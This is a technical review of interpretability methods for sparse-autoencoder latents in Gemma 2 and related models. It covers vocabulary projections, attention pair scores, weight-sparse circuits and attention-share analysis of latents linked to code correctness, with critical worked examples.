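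The first number is the Levenshtein similarity of the top ten tokens, which compares their spelling. For a pair of tokens, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other is divided by the length of the longer one, and the result is subtracted from 1. `None` and `none` differ in one of four characters, so their similarity is 0.75. `none` and `NONE` differ in all four, so their similarity is 0. The second number is the average cosine similarity between the tokens' embeddings, which is also high for synonyms and translations. One latent in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "cold", which have few letters in common but similar embeddings.

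The third number is the entropy of a softmax over the top 100 scores. It is low when a few tokens score much higher than the rest and reaches its maximum of 4.605 when all 100 score the same. Liu and Deng found that without normalization, the entropy clusters near the maximum because the differences between scores are too small for the softmax to give some tokens much more probability than others.

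A latent counts as "semantic" if it passes all three criteria. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. For Gemma-2-2B this is layer 16, where the spelling cutoff is 0.157. The ten tokens printed for L19-5441 have an average spelling score of about 0.17, assuming one token in each duplicate pair starts with a space. Although seven of the ten tokens mean "none", the list only just passes because changes of case and translations lower the average.

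On average across layers, 24.01% of latents pass in Gemma-2-2B and 25.62% in Gemma-2-9B. These percentages depend on the cutoffs. In Gemma-2-2B, 50.4% of latents pass with cutoffs at the 25th percentile and 9.9% with cutoffs at the 75th. The pattern across depth changes much less with the cutoffs. In both Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again toward the end.

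Latents that prepare the next token would explain the right side of the U, but the left side probably has a different cause. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so an early-layer latent that represents the input token `None` is likely to have a decoder direction similar to that token's embedding, and therefore a high score for `None` as an output. The latent's list of top output tokens then looks convincing even though it describes the input.

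The results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, support this explanation. Its pass rate for the vocabulary projection is near zero in the first layers and rises to over 50% in the last. Liu and Deng also multiplied the encoder direction by the embedding to estimate which input tokens activate a latent. The pass rate for this test was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model.

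To test whether the projections predict how a running model behaves, Liu and Deng selected 100 semantic latents per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took the text that activated each latent most strongly, cut it off at the token where the activation peaked, and set the latent's activation to zero. They measured how much the logit of the latent's top token changed. For comparison, they did the same with a second latent from the same layer that was active at the same position but failed all three criteria.

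Removing the semantic latent changed the logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other latent. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. In Gemma-2-9B, the effect was largest at layer 40, close to the output.

The comparison is less strict than it looks. Liu and Deng measured both changes on the semantic latent's own top token, which the second latent had no particular reason to affect. They also compared the complete output distributions, where the semantic latents had far larger effects too. But they matched the two latents only by the length of their decoder directions, and in Gemma Scope every decoder direction has length one. The size of the vector they removed therefore depended on the activation, which they didn't match. The semantic latent was at its peak, while the second latent only had to be active, so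 part of the gap may come from a difference in activation strength. They also report absolute changes, so removing a latent would count as a success even if it *raised* the logit of the latent's top token.

The criteria also suit code poorly because related tokens, such as `)` and `]`, can have a Levenshtein similarity of zero. Liu and Deng validated their classification with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which judged whether each latent's top five tokens expressed one meaning. Its judgments agreed well with the criteria (Cohen's κ averaged 0.83), but they had instructed it to treat lists dominated by punctuation or code symbols as not coherent. A latent that precisely controls brackets or indentation could therefore fail both tests. The criteria are useful for finding latents that promote words, but failing them is weak evidence that a latent in a code model has no clear effect on the output.

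### Tokens that activate a latent and tokens it promotes

A readable list can describe a latent's input, its output or both. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two separately for 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Both scores use the top 20 tokens from the vocabulary projection. The input score is the share of a latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20.

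For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and greatly increased the latent's activation. Of the 20 projected tokens, they took the one that the model now ranked highest and calculated

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. If one of the 20 tokens becomes the model's first choice with a probability of 0.8, the score is close to 0.8.

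In the first half of both models, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Both scores were low in the layers between, and few latents in either model scored high on both.

Two latents from Gemma-2-2B show the difference. One in layer 8 has several spellings of "primary" as its top tokens, with an input score of 0.822 and an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues strongly increased its activation, the model repeated "school" rather than "primary", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, in layer 22, has variants of "hair" as its top tokens, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Increasing its activation moderately produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair, while increasing it too much produced "hair" over and over.

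The second case closely resembles what happened with L25-2853. Gemma Scope's autoencoder for layer 25 decomposes the residual stream after the last layer, so no attention head or MLP can respond to the latent. It affects the output only through the direct path, which the vocabulary projection captures apart from normalization. The projection predicts that a strong push along the decoder direction will produce eights. When Tahimic and Cheng added 287 times that direction, the model's programs filled up with the token `8`. They conclude that their separation score failed to find a useful "incorrect" latent. The projection supports this conclusion, because a latent that promotes "eight" can break any program without being related to programming errors.

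The list doesn't explain why this latent was active more often before failing programs. It may respond to eights in the test cases, and these may be more common in arithmetic problems or longer prompts. A researcher could replace each `8` in the prompts with another digit and see whether the activation drops.

L19-5441 is about three quarters of the way through the model, in the range where Arad and colleagues found input scores near zero. At this depth, the tokens a latent promotes usually aren't the ones that activate it. This latent may be an exception, but its list of promoted tokens is poor evidence that null indicators activate it. The list also doesn't explain a connection with failure. A program is unlikely to start with `None`, so a modest increase in its logit at the end of the prompt, right after `# Solution:`, would rarely change the output. Any effect the latent has on whether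 the program passes therefore probably comes through the six remaining layers.

Arad and colleagues also used the output score to choose latents for steering. They counted how often the top 20 tokens appeared in texts generated under steering. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 appearances per text without a filter, and between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only latents with an output score above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no improvement. This measure overlaps with the filter, because both are higher for latents that make the model produce their projected tokens.

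They therefore also tested the filter on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates steered texts for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of a concept. In Gemma-2-9B, requiring an output score of at least 0.1 raised the combined rating from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The paper claims a two- to threefold improvement, but this compares the filtered results with AxBench's own, lower figures for sparse autoencoders. Compared with the unfiltered latents in the same experiment, the gains are 86% and 21%. Each concept in the test has only one latent, so removing a latent also removes its concept, and the remaining concepts may be easier. Still, the filter takes little compute and excludes latents like the one for "primary". For latents in code models, neutral code, such as a function header, would probably be a better prompt than "In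 my experience,".

### Describing both sides of a latent

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested whether projected tokens improve the descriptions that language models write for latents. They gave GPT-4o mini one of three kinds of evidence: texts that strongly activate the latent, the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens in its vocabulary projection, or the tokens whose logits changed most when they amplified the latent on 32 random text snippets. Unlike the projection, the logit changes include the effects of later layers.

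They then tested each description in two ways. For the input side, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent according to the description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output side, a judge received three sets of generated texts, only one of which came from amplifying that latent. The judge had to pick the set that fitted the description, which random guessing would get right a third of the time.

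Descriptions based on activating texts did better than those based on output tokens on the input test, but worse on the output test. For latents in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the judge in the output test picked the right set for 49.2% of the descriptions based on activating texts and 56.5% of those based on the vocabulary projection. Descriptions that combined all three kinds of evidence did best on both tests. The projection did worse on the output test in early layers, as one would expect if many of the token lists from those layers describe inputs.

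In a manual comparison of 100 latents, the descriptions from activating texts and from projected tokens were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the projected tokens expressed a more general concept, and in 13%, the two had no clear relation. In the remaining 23%, each description covered a different aspect of the same function, so combining them can give a fuller account. One latent from the paper is active in sentences about business and competition and promotes the concept of war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

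L19-5441 might work in a similar way. It may activate when a task involves a function that might have nothing to return, and promote `None` as the return value. This would be a plausible role that doesn't involve detecting errors. Determining whether the latent does this or detects errors requires examining the texts that activate it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found a quick way to check whether projected tokens activate a latent. They tested latents that Neuronpedia listed as "dead" because no text in its dataset had activated them, giving Gemma-2-2B prompts built from the latents' own projected tokens and descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream. Most of the successes, including some for latents in MLP layers, needed only a start marker and a single token. For L19-5441, the test would be one prompt containing the start marker and `None`. A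 few lines of code with and without `None` would be more informative, since a lone token has no context.

Researchers now routinely interpret latents using both their activating contexts and their logit effects. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 both kinds of evidence to label latents from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that sends each token through eight of 128 subnetworks, called experts, in every layer. From the labels, they found that one expert mainly drives latents for Java and Android, and another mainly drives latents for front-end web code.

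Even a combined description misses effects that can't be expressed naturally in tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention latents that track position, and nesting depth is a comparable property in code. A latent that represents "two levels deep" would affect many tokens slightly, depending on what the line contains, so no list of 50 tokens would identify it.

### How whitespace and later layers can change an algorithm

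Latent L16-11225 promotes spaces, tabs and comments, yet steering with it sometimes repairs a program's logic. In Tahimic and Cheng's example, `char_frequency` should count how often each character occurs in a string, but the original program returns `dict.fromkeys(string, 0)`, which sets every count to zero. After they added the latent's direction, the model wrote a loop that counts correctly. Tahimic and Cheng cite this mismatch between the promoted tokens and the effect of steering as a reason to prefer steering experiments to lists of tokens.

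"Promotes spaces" can describe many different effects on the code, so the printed token list should at least give the length of each run of spaces. Gemma 2's vocabulary has separate tokens for runs of different lengths. After a line inside a function, four spaces continue the function's body, while eight may continue a loop. Spaces also separate operators from variables and words from each other in comments, and a comment can lead the model to write out a plan before the code. Because each token affects everything the model writes after it, a small push toward whitespace could result in a different program.

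Whitespace doesn't directly explain the repair of `char_frequency`, however. Both versions have the same header and indentation, and they diverge where the first continues with `return` and the second with `frequency`, the name of a new dictionary. Neither token is near the top of the complete projection, but both have a score in it. The direct path favors the token with the higher score, so it can explain the switch only if that token is `frequency`. When two programs diverge at a known token, comparing the scores of the two alternatives is more useful than looking at the top ten.

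Even a single token's score mixes several properties. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) separates them by training a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding, so that each token's weights become a sum of shared features. In one example, the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect" after the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The features that contribute most to this difference concern software defects, while others concern casing, spacing and punctuation. A similar breakdown for L16-11225 could show whether the latent promotes indentation specifically or any token that starts with a space. For L19-5441, the mix of lowercase, capitalized and uppercase spellings already suggests that the word matters more than its casing.

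The other explanation is that the effect comes from later layers. Nine layers follow layer 16, and any of them could respond to the latent's direction. Suppose a later MLP in the toy model adds twice the stream's first entry to its third. The latent's contribution of (0.6, 0.8, 0) then becomes (0.6, 0.8, 1.2). `None` still scores 1.4, but the newline rises from 0 to 1.2 and `return` from −0.1 to 1.1, and the projection shows neither increase.

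A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding the same multiple of the decoder direction after the last layer instead of at layer 16. The direct path would be the same, but no attention head or MLP would process the added vector. If the model still wrote the counting loop, the direct push toward certain tokens would be enough to explain the repair. If it didn't, later layers would be necessary for the repair.

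Fitted lenses are meant to include the effect of later layers in the projection. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses one such lens, the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and others. The method calculates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would change the final residual stream, then averages the results over many prompts and positions into a matrix J. For a direction d, each token's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector with Jd. The vocabulary projection is equivalent to setting J to the identity matrix.

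Averaging over all positions nearly erases the effect of a head that responds to a latent only inside a loop. The calculation also assumes small changes, while Tahimic and Cheng added 29 times the decoder direction of L16-11225. The result also depends on which texts the researcher averages over, a problem that *Sparse Readout Prism* calls "corpus conditionality". For the correctness latents, a suitable collection would be MBPP prompts and the programs Gemma-2-2B wrote for them, because few positions in ordinary web text require the model to choose between `return` and the start of a loop.

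## Reading a latent's links to attention heads from the weights

A latent whose top tokens have no recognizable pattern can still change the output by redirecting attention, and the weights provide some evidence about whether it does. Liu and Deng found that, in most layers of both Gemma 2 models, latents without a recognizable pattern had larger attention scores than latents with one. The two groups' scores overlap heavily, so the lack of a pattern is only weak evidence that a latent works through attention.

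### From a decoder direction to queries and keys

Because the residual stream is a sum of latents' contributions, a bias and an error, each query and key that a head computes from it is also a sum of such parts, ignoring normalization for now. An active latent i with decoder direction dᵢ adds a multiple of one vector to the query at its position and a multiple of another to the key:

qᵢ = W_Q dᵢ

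kᵢ = W_K dᵢ

In both cases the multiple is the latent's activation. The vectors depend only on the weights. In Gemma-2-2B, each vector has 256 entries, and each latent has one pair of vectors for each of the eight heads in the next layer.

Multiplying out the two sums in the head's score gives one term for every combination of a latent at the current position and a latent at the earlier one:

score = sum over all i and j of (fᵢ × gⱼ × sᵢⱼ) + bias terms + error terms

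sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / 16

Here fᵢ is the activation of latent i at the current position, and gⱼ is the activation of latent j at the earlier one. The pair score sᵢⱼ is the part a researcher can calculate without running the model.

Suppose the latent that is active inside unclosed brackets has a pair score of 0.5 with a latent for opening brackets and −0.25 with a latent for commas. Where the first latent has an activation of 2, an opening bracket with an activation of 3 gains 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 points, and a comma with an activation of 2 loses 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1 point. The difference of 4 points multiplies the odds of attending to the bracket rather than the comma by e^4, or about 55. If the first latent were half as active, the factor would be e^2, or about 7.

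A latent with a long query vector qᵢ should be able to redirect its own position's attention, and one with a long key vector kᵢ should be able to change how much attention its position gets. Whether attention rises or falls depends on the latents at the other position, so the pair score is also needed. The order of the pair matters because a latent for unclosed brackets may direct attention to opening brackets without the reverse being true.

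A latent that Tahimic and Cheng measured at the last token of the prompt could act through the query, by changing what the model collects from the task description and the tests before it writes the first token. It could also act through the key and affect every later token of the program, because each of them can attend back to the end of the prompt.

With 16,384 latents, a single head has about 268 million pair scores, and some will be high by chance. Two random directions in a 256-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.06, but the best of 16,384 random keys would have a similarity of about 0.25 with a given query. A latent's ten strongest partners will therefore look meaningful even if they match only by chance. Repeating the calculation with random vectors in place of the decoder direction would show how high a score must be to exceed what chance would produce.

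### Query specialists and key hubs

Liu and Deng calculated these scores for every pair of latents in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged each query latent's scores over all keys, then summed these averages for each head. In the Gemma models, the totals were negative in the early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle. In Llama, they were negative almost everywhere but largest in magnitude in the middle layers. They conclude that latents in the middle layers are most involved in attention.

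The average score is a poor measure of how much a latent can redirect attention. They point out that Llama's negative scores aren't a problem because a softmax ignores any amount added to all scores, but this applies equally to Gemma's positive scores. A latent that scores 5 with each of three keys averages 5 but spreads its attention evenly, while one that scores 2, 0 and −2 averages zero but gives 87% of its attention to the first key. The spread of a latent's scores across keys would be a better measure.

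Their second analysis does depend on the spread. For each query latent, they applied a softmax to its scores with all the latents in the autoencoder, as if these were the positions it could attend to. A latent counts as a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, its ten strongest keys together receive more than 95% of this simulated attention. It counts as a "key hub" if, in at least one head, the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

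| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.54% | 2.90% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.82% | 6.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.75% | 0.85% |

Hubs are rarer partly because their criterion is harder to meet. A query latent always has 100% of its attention to distribute, while a key has to draw more attention than competing keys from each of several queries. In the Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, which matches Gemma 2's alternation between attention to a local window and attention to the whole text. Llama doesn't alternate between attention types and doesn't show this pattern.

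However, the simulated competition never takes place in a real prompt. A head distributes attention among positions, and the key at each position combines all the latents active there, so two latents on the same token add to one score instead of competing. The simulation also has too many competitors. If all other keys score zero, the top ten of 16,384 must each score about 10.3 to receive 95% of the attention between them, but at most a few hundred latents are likely to be active at a real position. Liu and Deng mention this and consider their criteria strict for that reason.

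Their normalization has the opposite effect. They normalize each decoder direction on its own, as in their vocabulary projection, so its query and key are as large as they would be if the latent were the only thing in the residual stream. If two latents each account for a tenth of the stream's length at their positions, they contribute only a hundredth of the simulated value to the score. A lead of 10.3 then shrinks to 0.1, which changes the odds by about 11%.

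To check whether normalization matters, they ranked latents with and without it in 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B. The rankings were very similar, with average correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 depending on the layer. But Gemma Scope's decoder directions all have the same length, so dividing by that length can't change the ranking. At most, the comparison detects the effect of the normalization's learned scales. It also can't validate the 95% and 25% thresholds, because a softmax depends on the differences between scores as well as their order.

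### Removing the flagged latents

The percentages in the table are therefore hard to interpret, but the criteria might still pick out latents that affect attention. Liu and Deng tested this in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B with up to 100 flagged latents per layer. As in their experiment on promoted tokens, they compared removing each latent with removing a second one active at the same position. This time they measured the change in attention in the head identified from the weights, and the second latent met neither criterion in any head.

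For query specialists, they measured how much attention from the latent's position changed, using the KL divergence between the attention weights before and after. The median was between 0.010 and 0.246, depending on the layer. For scale, a change from an even split between two positions to a split of 62% to 38% has a KL divergence of about 0.03. The specialist had a larger effect than the other latent in 93% to 100% of pairs, and the median ratio of the specialist's effect to the other latent's ranged from 43 to 2,161 across layers.

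For key hubs, they kept the text after the latent's position and measured how much later positions attended to it. The median ratios were between 9 and 37, and the hub had the larger effect in 88% to 98% of pairs. The changes were small, between 0.01 and 0.3 percentage points, but they are averages over all later positions, typically 50 to 80, and could hide a large effect on a few. For example, an average change of 0.2 points over 60 positions could come from a 12-point change at one position.

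The large ratios are good evidence that the criteria find latents that influence attention. Their exact size is less reliable because Liu and Deng again didn't match the two latents' activations. Comparing the flagged head with other heads in the same layer would avoid this problem, since the latent and its activation would be the same.

The experiment also does not test the pair scores. The weights predict which keys a query specialist attends to, but the KL divergence is equally large whether attention moves away from those keys or from others. For hubs, the reported sizes are again absolute values, so a latent that *reduces* attention to its position counts as a success. If the weights suggest that a latent directs attention to opening brackets, the experiment should test whether removing it lowers attention to them.

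### What a pair score leaves out

Gemma 2 encodes position by rotating the entries of each query and key in pairs, through an angle that grows with the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token. If that pair is (1, 0) in both the query and the key before rotation, it contributes 1 to the dot product at distance zero, 0.54 at one token, −0.42 at two and −0.99 at three. The slowest pair turns by only about 0.0001 radians per token, so its contribution hardly changes over a short prompt.

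The pair score omits rotation, so it describes a position attending to itself. A latent at `# Solution:` might direct attention to a test case 50 tokens earlier, and at that distance the score could be much lower or have the opposite sign. Rotating kⱼ for distances of 1, 10 and 50 tokens before taking the dot product takes little extra work and can show whether a head attends more to nearby tokens or responds to the latent at any distance.

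Many high-scoring pairs never occur in the same text. For example, the strongest key for a latent that responds to Python exercises might be a latent for legal citations, which no MBPP prompt is likely to activate. To remove such pairs, a researcher can run the model once on the relevant prompts and keep only the latents that are active somewhere in them. A key also can't come later in the text than its query, so at the end of the prompt, latents in the program that follows can't be keys.

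A latent can also affect attention through the bias terms, which don't depend on a pair of latents. These terms include the product of the latent's key with the part of the query that is the same at every position, so the latent can attract attention from all later positions, whatever latents are active there.

Liu and Deng looked only at the attention block directly after each autoencoder, and they acknowledge that this misses latents that act on later layers. L16-11225, Tahimic and Cheng's "correct-steering" latent, could influence 72 heads, eight in each of layers 17 to 25. The same formula works for all of them, as long as the decoder direction is still present in the residual stream. The further away a head is, the more the layers in between may have added to the stream or cancelled from it. Including more distant heads also produces more scores, which makes it more likely that one will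 be high by chance.

### Finding the heads that produce a latent

The weights can also indicate which heads a latent comes from if the autoencoder reconstructs an attention block's output before W_O combines the heads, as in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024). At that point, each head's result still has its own section of the vector. In Gemma-2-2B, the vector would have eight sections of 256 entries.

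A latent's decoder direction divides into the same sections. Kissane and colleagues measure the length of each one and divide it by the sum of the lengths. Take a toy model with three heads and two entries per head, and a latent with this decoder direction:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section of the decoder direction | (0.64, 0.48) | (0.36, 0.48) | (0, 0) |
| Length | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
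| Share | 57% | 43% | 0% |

Kissane and colleagues call the length of a head's section of the decoder direction a proxy for how strongly the head writes the latent. A large share doesn't prove that the head activated the latent, because activation depends on the encoder direction. Suppose the encoder direction has the sections (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0) for heads 1, 2 and 3. If the results of heads 1 and 2 on some prompt are (0.5, 3) and (0, 1), head 1 adds 0.5 to the latent's input and head 2 adds 2. Head 2 then provides 80% of the input despite its smaller share of the decoder direction. Kissane and colleagues complement the decoder measure with this calculation, which needs a real prompt.

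A large share may also overstate a head's effect on the rest of the model, because the lengths are measured before W_O is applied, and W_O can shrink one head's section much more than another's. Multiplying each section by its part of W_O first would give the length of the vector the head adds to the residual stream.

Kissane and colleagues used the shares to find the ten latents most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, then examined each head through those latents. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. Knowing which head a latent comes from therefore explains little about the latent unless one also knows what the head does in that context. The researchers could interpret about 80% of the latents they sampled in GPT-2 Small, but only 66% of 30 latents in Gemma-2B, the largest model they studied.

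### Why MLPs interrupt the trail

Kissane and colleagues extended their method to trace a latent back through several attention blocks. They hold the attention weights and normalization fixed at their values on a given prompt, which makes each block's output a sum of contributions from earlier positions and latents. The method can't trace back through MLPs in this way, because they are nonlinear and their output doesn't split into a separate contribution from each input.

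Suppose a neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If latent A contributes 0.8 to the input and latent B contributes 0.5, the neuron outputs 0.3. With either latent alone, it would output zero. The 0.3 therefore can't be meaningfully divided between A and B, and no fixed weight from A to the output is right for every prompt.

The usual solution is a local linear approximation. The researcher calculates how the neuron's output responds to a very small change in each input on a given prompt, then treats these slopes as weights. Here the slope for A is 1, which predicts that removing A would lower the output by 0.8. The actual drop is 0.3, because the output can't fall below zero. On a prompt without B, the slope for A is 0, although a larger activation of A would switch the neuron on. A link that passes through an MLP is therefore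 an estimate for small changes on one prompt, and the errors can grow with each additional MLP on the path.

How serious this is depends on how many latents share a neuron. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured this sharing in a small model that writes children's stories, using crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers from one set of latents. On average, the latent that contributed most to a neuron accounted for only about 30% of the total. Keeping just that latent at each neuron in the model's second layer preserved 10% of the performance that the full set recovered. In a model like this, most effects of a latent through an MLP depend on which other latents are active.

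### Models with weights that are easier to read

Another approach is to train the model so that its weights are readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python and forced almost all weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from only a few entries of the residual stream. This favors single entries with a clear meaning, which can be found without an autoencoder.

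One task requires the model to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The mechanism for this has nine connections. The first MLP writes two values at the opening mark. One is positive for both single and double quotes, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first value as its key and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

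This example also illustrates the bias terms. The query at the end of the string is constant, so no latent has to be active there for the head to find the opening mark. If Gemma-2-2B used the same mechanism, a search through pair scores would miss it.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its first head has queries close to zero, so it attends about equally to all positions and in effect calculates the proportion of tokens that are opening brackets. If the proportion is high, a later head classifies the list as nested. Searching only for long query vectors would miss the first head, because it works by averaging values.

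Gao and colleagues used the weights to predict where this circuit would fail. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give a proportion of 0.05, lower than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten tokens. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it does. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list makes it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Ordinary models of similar ability also misread long nested lists, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

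On simple tasks like these, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same performance. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and even their circuits aren't always easy to trace. The quotation circuit has 41 connections to the rest of the model. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and some parts that the simplified account omits have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their internal states. Changing the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quote instead of a double one. They call these results preliminary.

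Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how many of the remaining weights have a simple role. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function to identify those positions. They then restored the weight only at the positions the function selected. The function passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

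On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed the test reliably, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on general text. In a fairer comparison, between two models with the same architecture trained on the same stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. So even in models designed to be readable, most nonzero weights lack a short description of when they matter. Some may have a role that the test can't capture, because the functions mostly checked a token and its immediate neighbors, and none tracked whether a string was still open.

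## Measuring how a latent shifts attention across the prompt

Pair scores identify heads that could respond to a latent. A researcher can test whether they do by adding the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream and comparing the attention weights with and without it. An MBPP prompt often has more than a hundred tokens, so Tahimic and Cheng summed the weights for each part of the prompt instead of comparing them token by token.

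### From attention weights to shares

The researcher first marks which tokens belong to the task description, the test cases and the code initiator, then chooses a position whose attention to record. Tahimic and Cheng chose the last token of the prompt. They recorded its attention weights in all eight heads of one layer, added up the weights that fell on each part, and converted the sums to percentages:

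attention share of a part = 100 × (attention to that part) / (attention to all parts)

They measured this share without steering and with it, then subtracted the unsteered share from the steered one. For L16-11225, the "correct-steering" latent, they recorded attention in layer 16 and added 29 times its decoder direction. For L25-2853, the "incorrect-steering" latent, they recorded attention in layer 25 and added 287 times its decoder direction.

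If the three parts make up the total, their shares sum to 100 and the changes in those shares sum to zero. Tahimic and Cheng report three of the changes below and say that the description never lost more than 8 points. The other entries follow from these figures.

| Change in share, in points | Correct-steering | Incorrect-steering |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | +14.60 | −12.69 |
| Code initiator | −6.60 to −14.60 | +17.54 |
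| Problem description | 0 to −8 | −4.85 |

They conclude that successful code generation depends on attending to test cases rather than problem descriptions, and recommend prompts that prioritize concrete examples over detailed descriptions. They also write that both directions ignore the problem text.

The description's losses don't support that last claim. Under incorrect-steering, the initiator gained 17.54 points of attention that other parts of the prompt had to lose, and the description lost less than the tests did. A drop from 40% to 35% would still leave the description with plenty of attention.

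### How a share can rise while attention falls

The softmax distributes all of a head's attention, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. In that case, many heads put most of their attention on the start-of-text token, which every position can attend to. Tokens that collect attention this way are called attention sinks.

Attention sinks can dominate any summary of attention. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision model to reconstruct pictures of attention weights. They had to take the logarithm of the weights first because a few tokens received most of the attention and would otherwise have dominated the training error.

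Tahimic and Cheng don't specify whether their total includes the start marker. Leaving it out can turn a fall in attention into a rise in share, as in this invented example:

| | Attention before | Attention after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.60 | 0.80 | – | – |
| Description | 0.12 | 0.04 | 30% | 20% |
| Test cases | 0.20 | 0.13 | 50% | 65% |
| Initiator | 0.08 | 0.03 | 20% | 15% |

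The tests' normalized share of attention rises by 15 points, about as much as in the published result, although the head's total attention to them falls by 35%. The head has largely stopped attending to the prompt, and the tests have lost less attention than the other parts. Reporting the unnormalized sums, with the start marker as a fourth part, would let readers rule this out.

The length of each part of the prompt also affects its share of attention. Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens of description, 120 tokens of tests and 4 tokens of initiator. A head that attends equally to every token puts 73% of its attention on the tests because they are longer. If steering disrupts a head's usual attention pattern, its attention becomes more even and the longest part receives a larger share.

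Suppose the description, tests and initiator start with shares of 35%, 45% and 20%, and steering moves each share halfway to its value under equal attention. The new shares are about 30%, 59% and 11%. The tests gain 14 points, the description loses 5 and the initiator loses 9, so all three changes fit the table for correct-steering. A researcher could distinguish this evening-out of attention from a real preference for tests by also reporting attention per token, or the entropy of the weights, which rises as attention becomes more even.

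### Which heads could have responded

Each autoencoder that Tahimic and Cheng used decomposes the residual stream at the end of a layer, after the attention block and the MLP. A vector added there can't change the attention weights that layer has already computed. If they had added the directions at the ends of layers 16 and 25, steering would not have changed the last prompt token's attention in those layers.

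They found large differences, so the vectors probably entered earlier, perhaps at the layer's input. A direction from the end of one layer may still have a similar effect one layer earlier, because the residual stream changes gradually. But the result then describes an artificial situation, because in the unmodified model L16-11225 becomes active only after the heads in layer 16 have finished, and only the 72 heads in layers 17 to 25 could respond to it.

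No attention heads come after L25-2853, because layer 25 is the last. Inserting its direction at an earlier layer may shift attention toward the initiator, but the latent never has this effect when the model runs normally. The changes of −12.69 and +17.54 points are therefore not evidence about its role.

Recording the attention weights in every layer would show where the vector entered. If it enters at the end of layer 16, the weights in layers 0 to 16 must be the same in both runs, and the first differences must appear in layer 17.

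### Steering strength, averaging and controls

Tahimic and Cheng emphasize the 27.29-point gap between the attention the tests gain under correct-steering and the attention they lose under incorrect-steering. The two figures come from different layers, and the incorrect-steering vector was about ten times as long. The researchers chose a strength of 29 for correct-steering to repair as many programs as possible. They chose 287 for incorrect-steering to break programs while keeping the code's tokens similar, but at that strength even their control latent made the output degenerate.

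For a rough sense of scale, Ferrando and colleagues used strengths between 400 and 550 in their refusal experiments. They describe these as about twice the length of the residual stream in the layers concerned, which puts that length at roughly 200 to 275. The length varies between layers, but suppose it is 250 and the added vector is perpendicular to the stream.

Adding a vector of length 287 then increases the stream's length to √(250² + 287²), or about 381. Gemma 2 rescales the stream before each attention block, so the stream's original content shrinks to 250/381, or 66%, of its usual size. Any vector of that length would have this effect, whatever its direction. At a strength of 29, the original content keeps more than 99% of its size, so the change under correct-steering is less likely to be a side effect of the vector's length.

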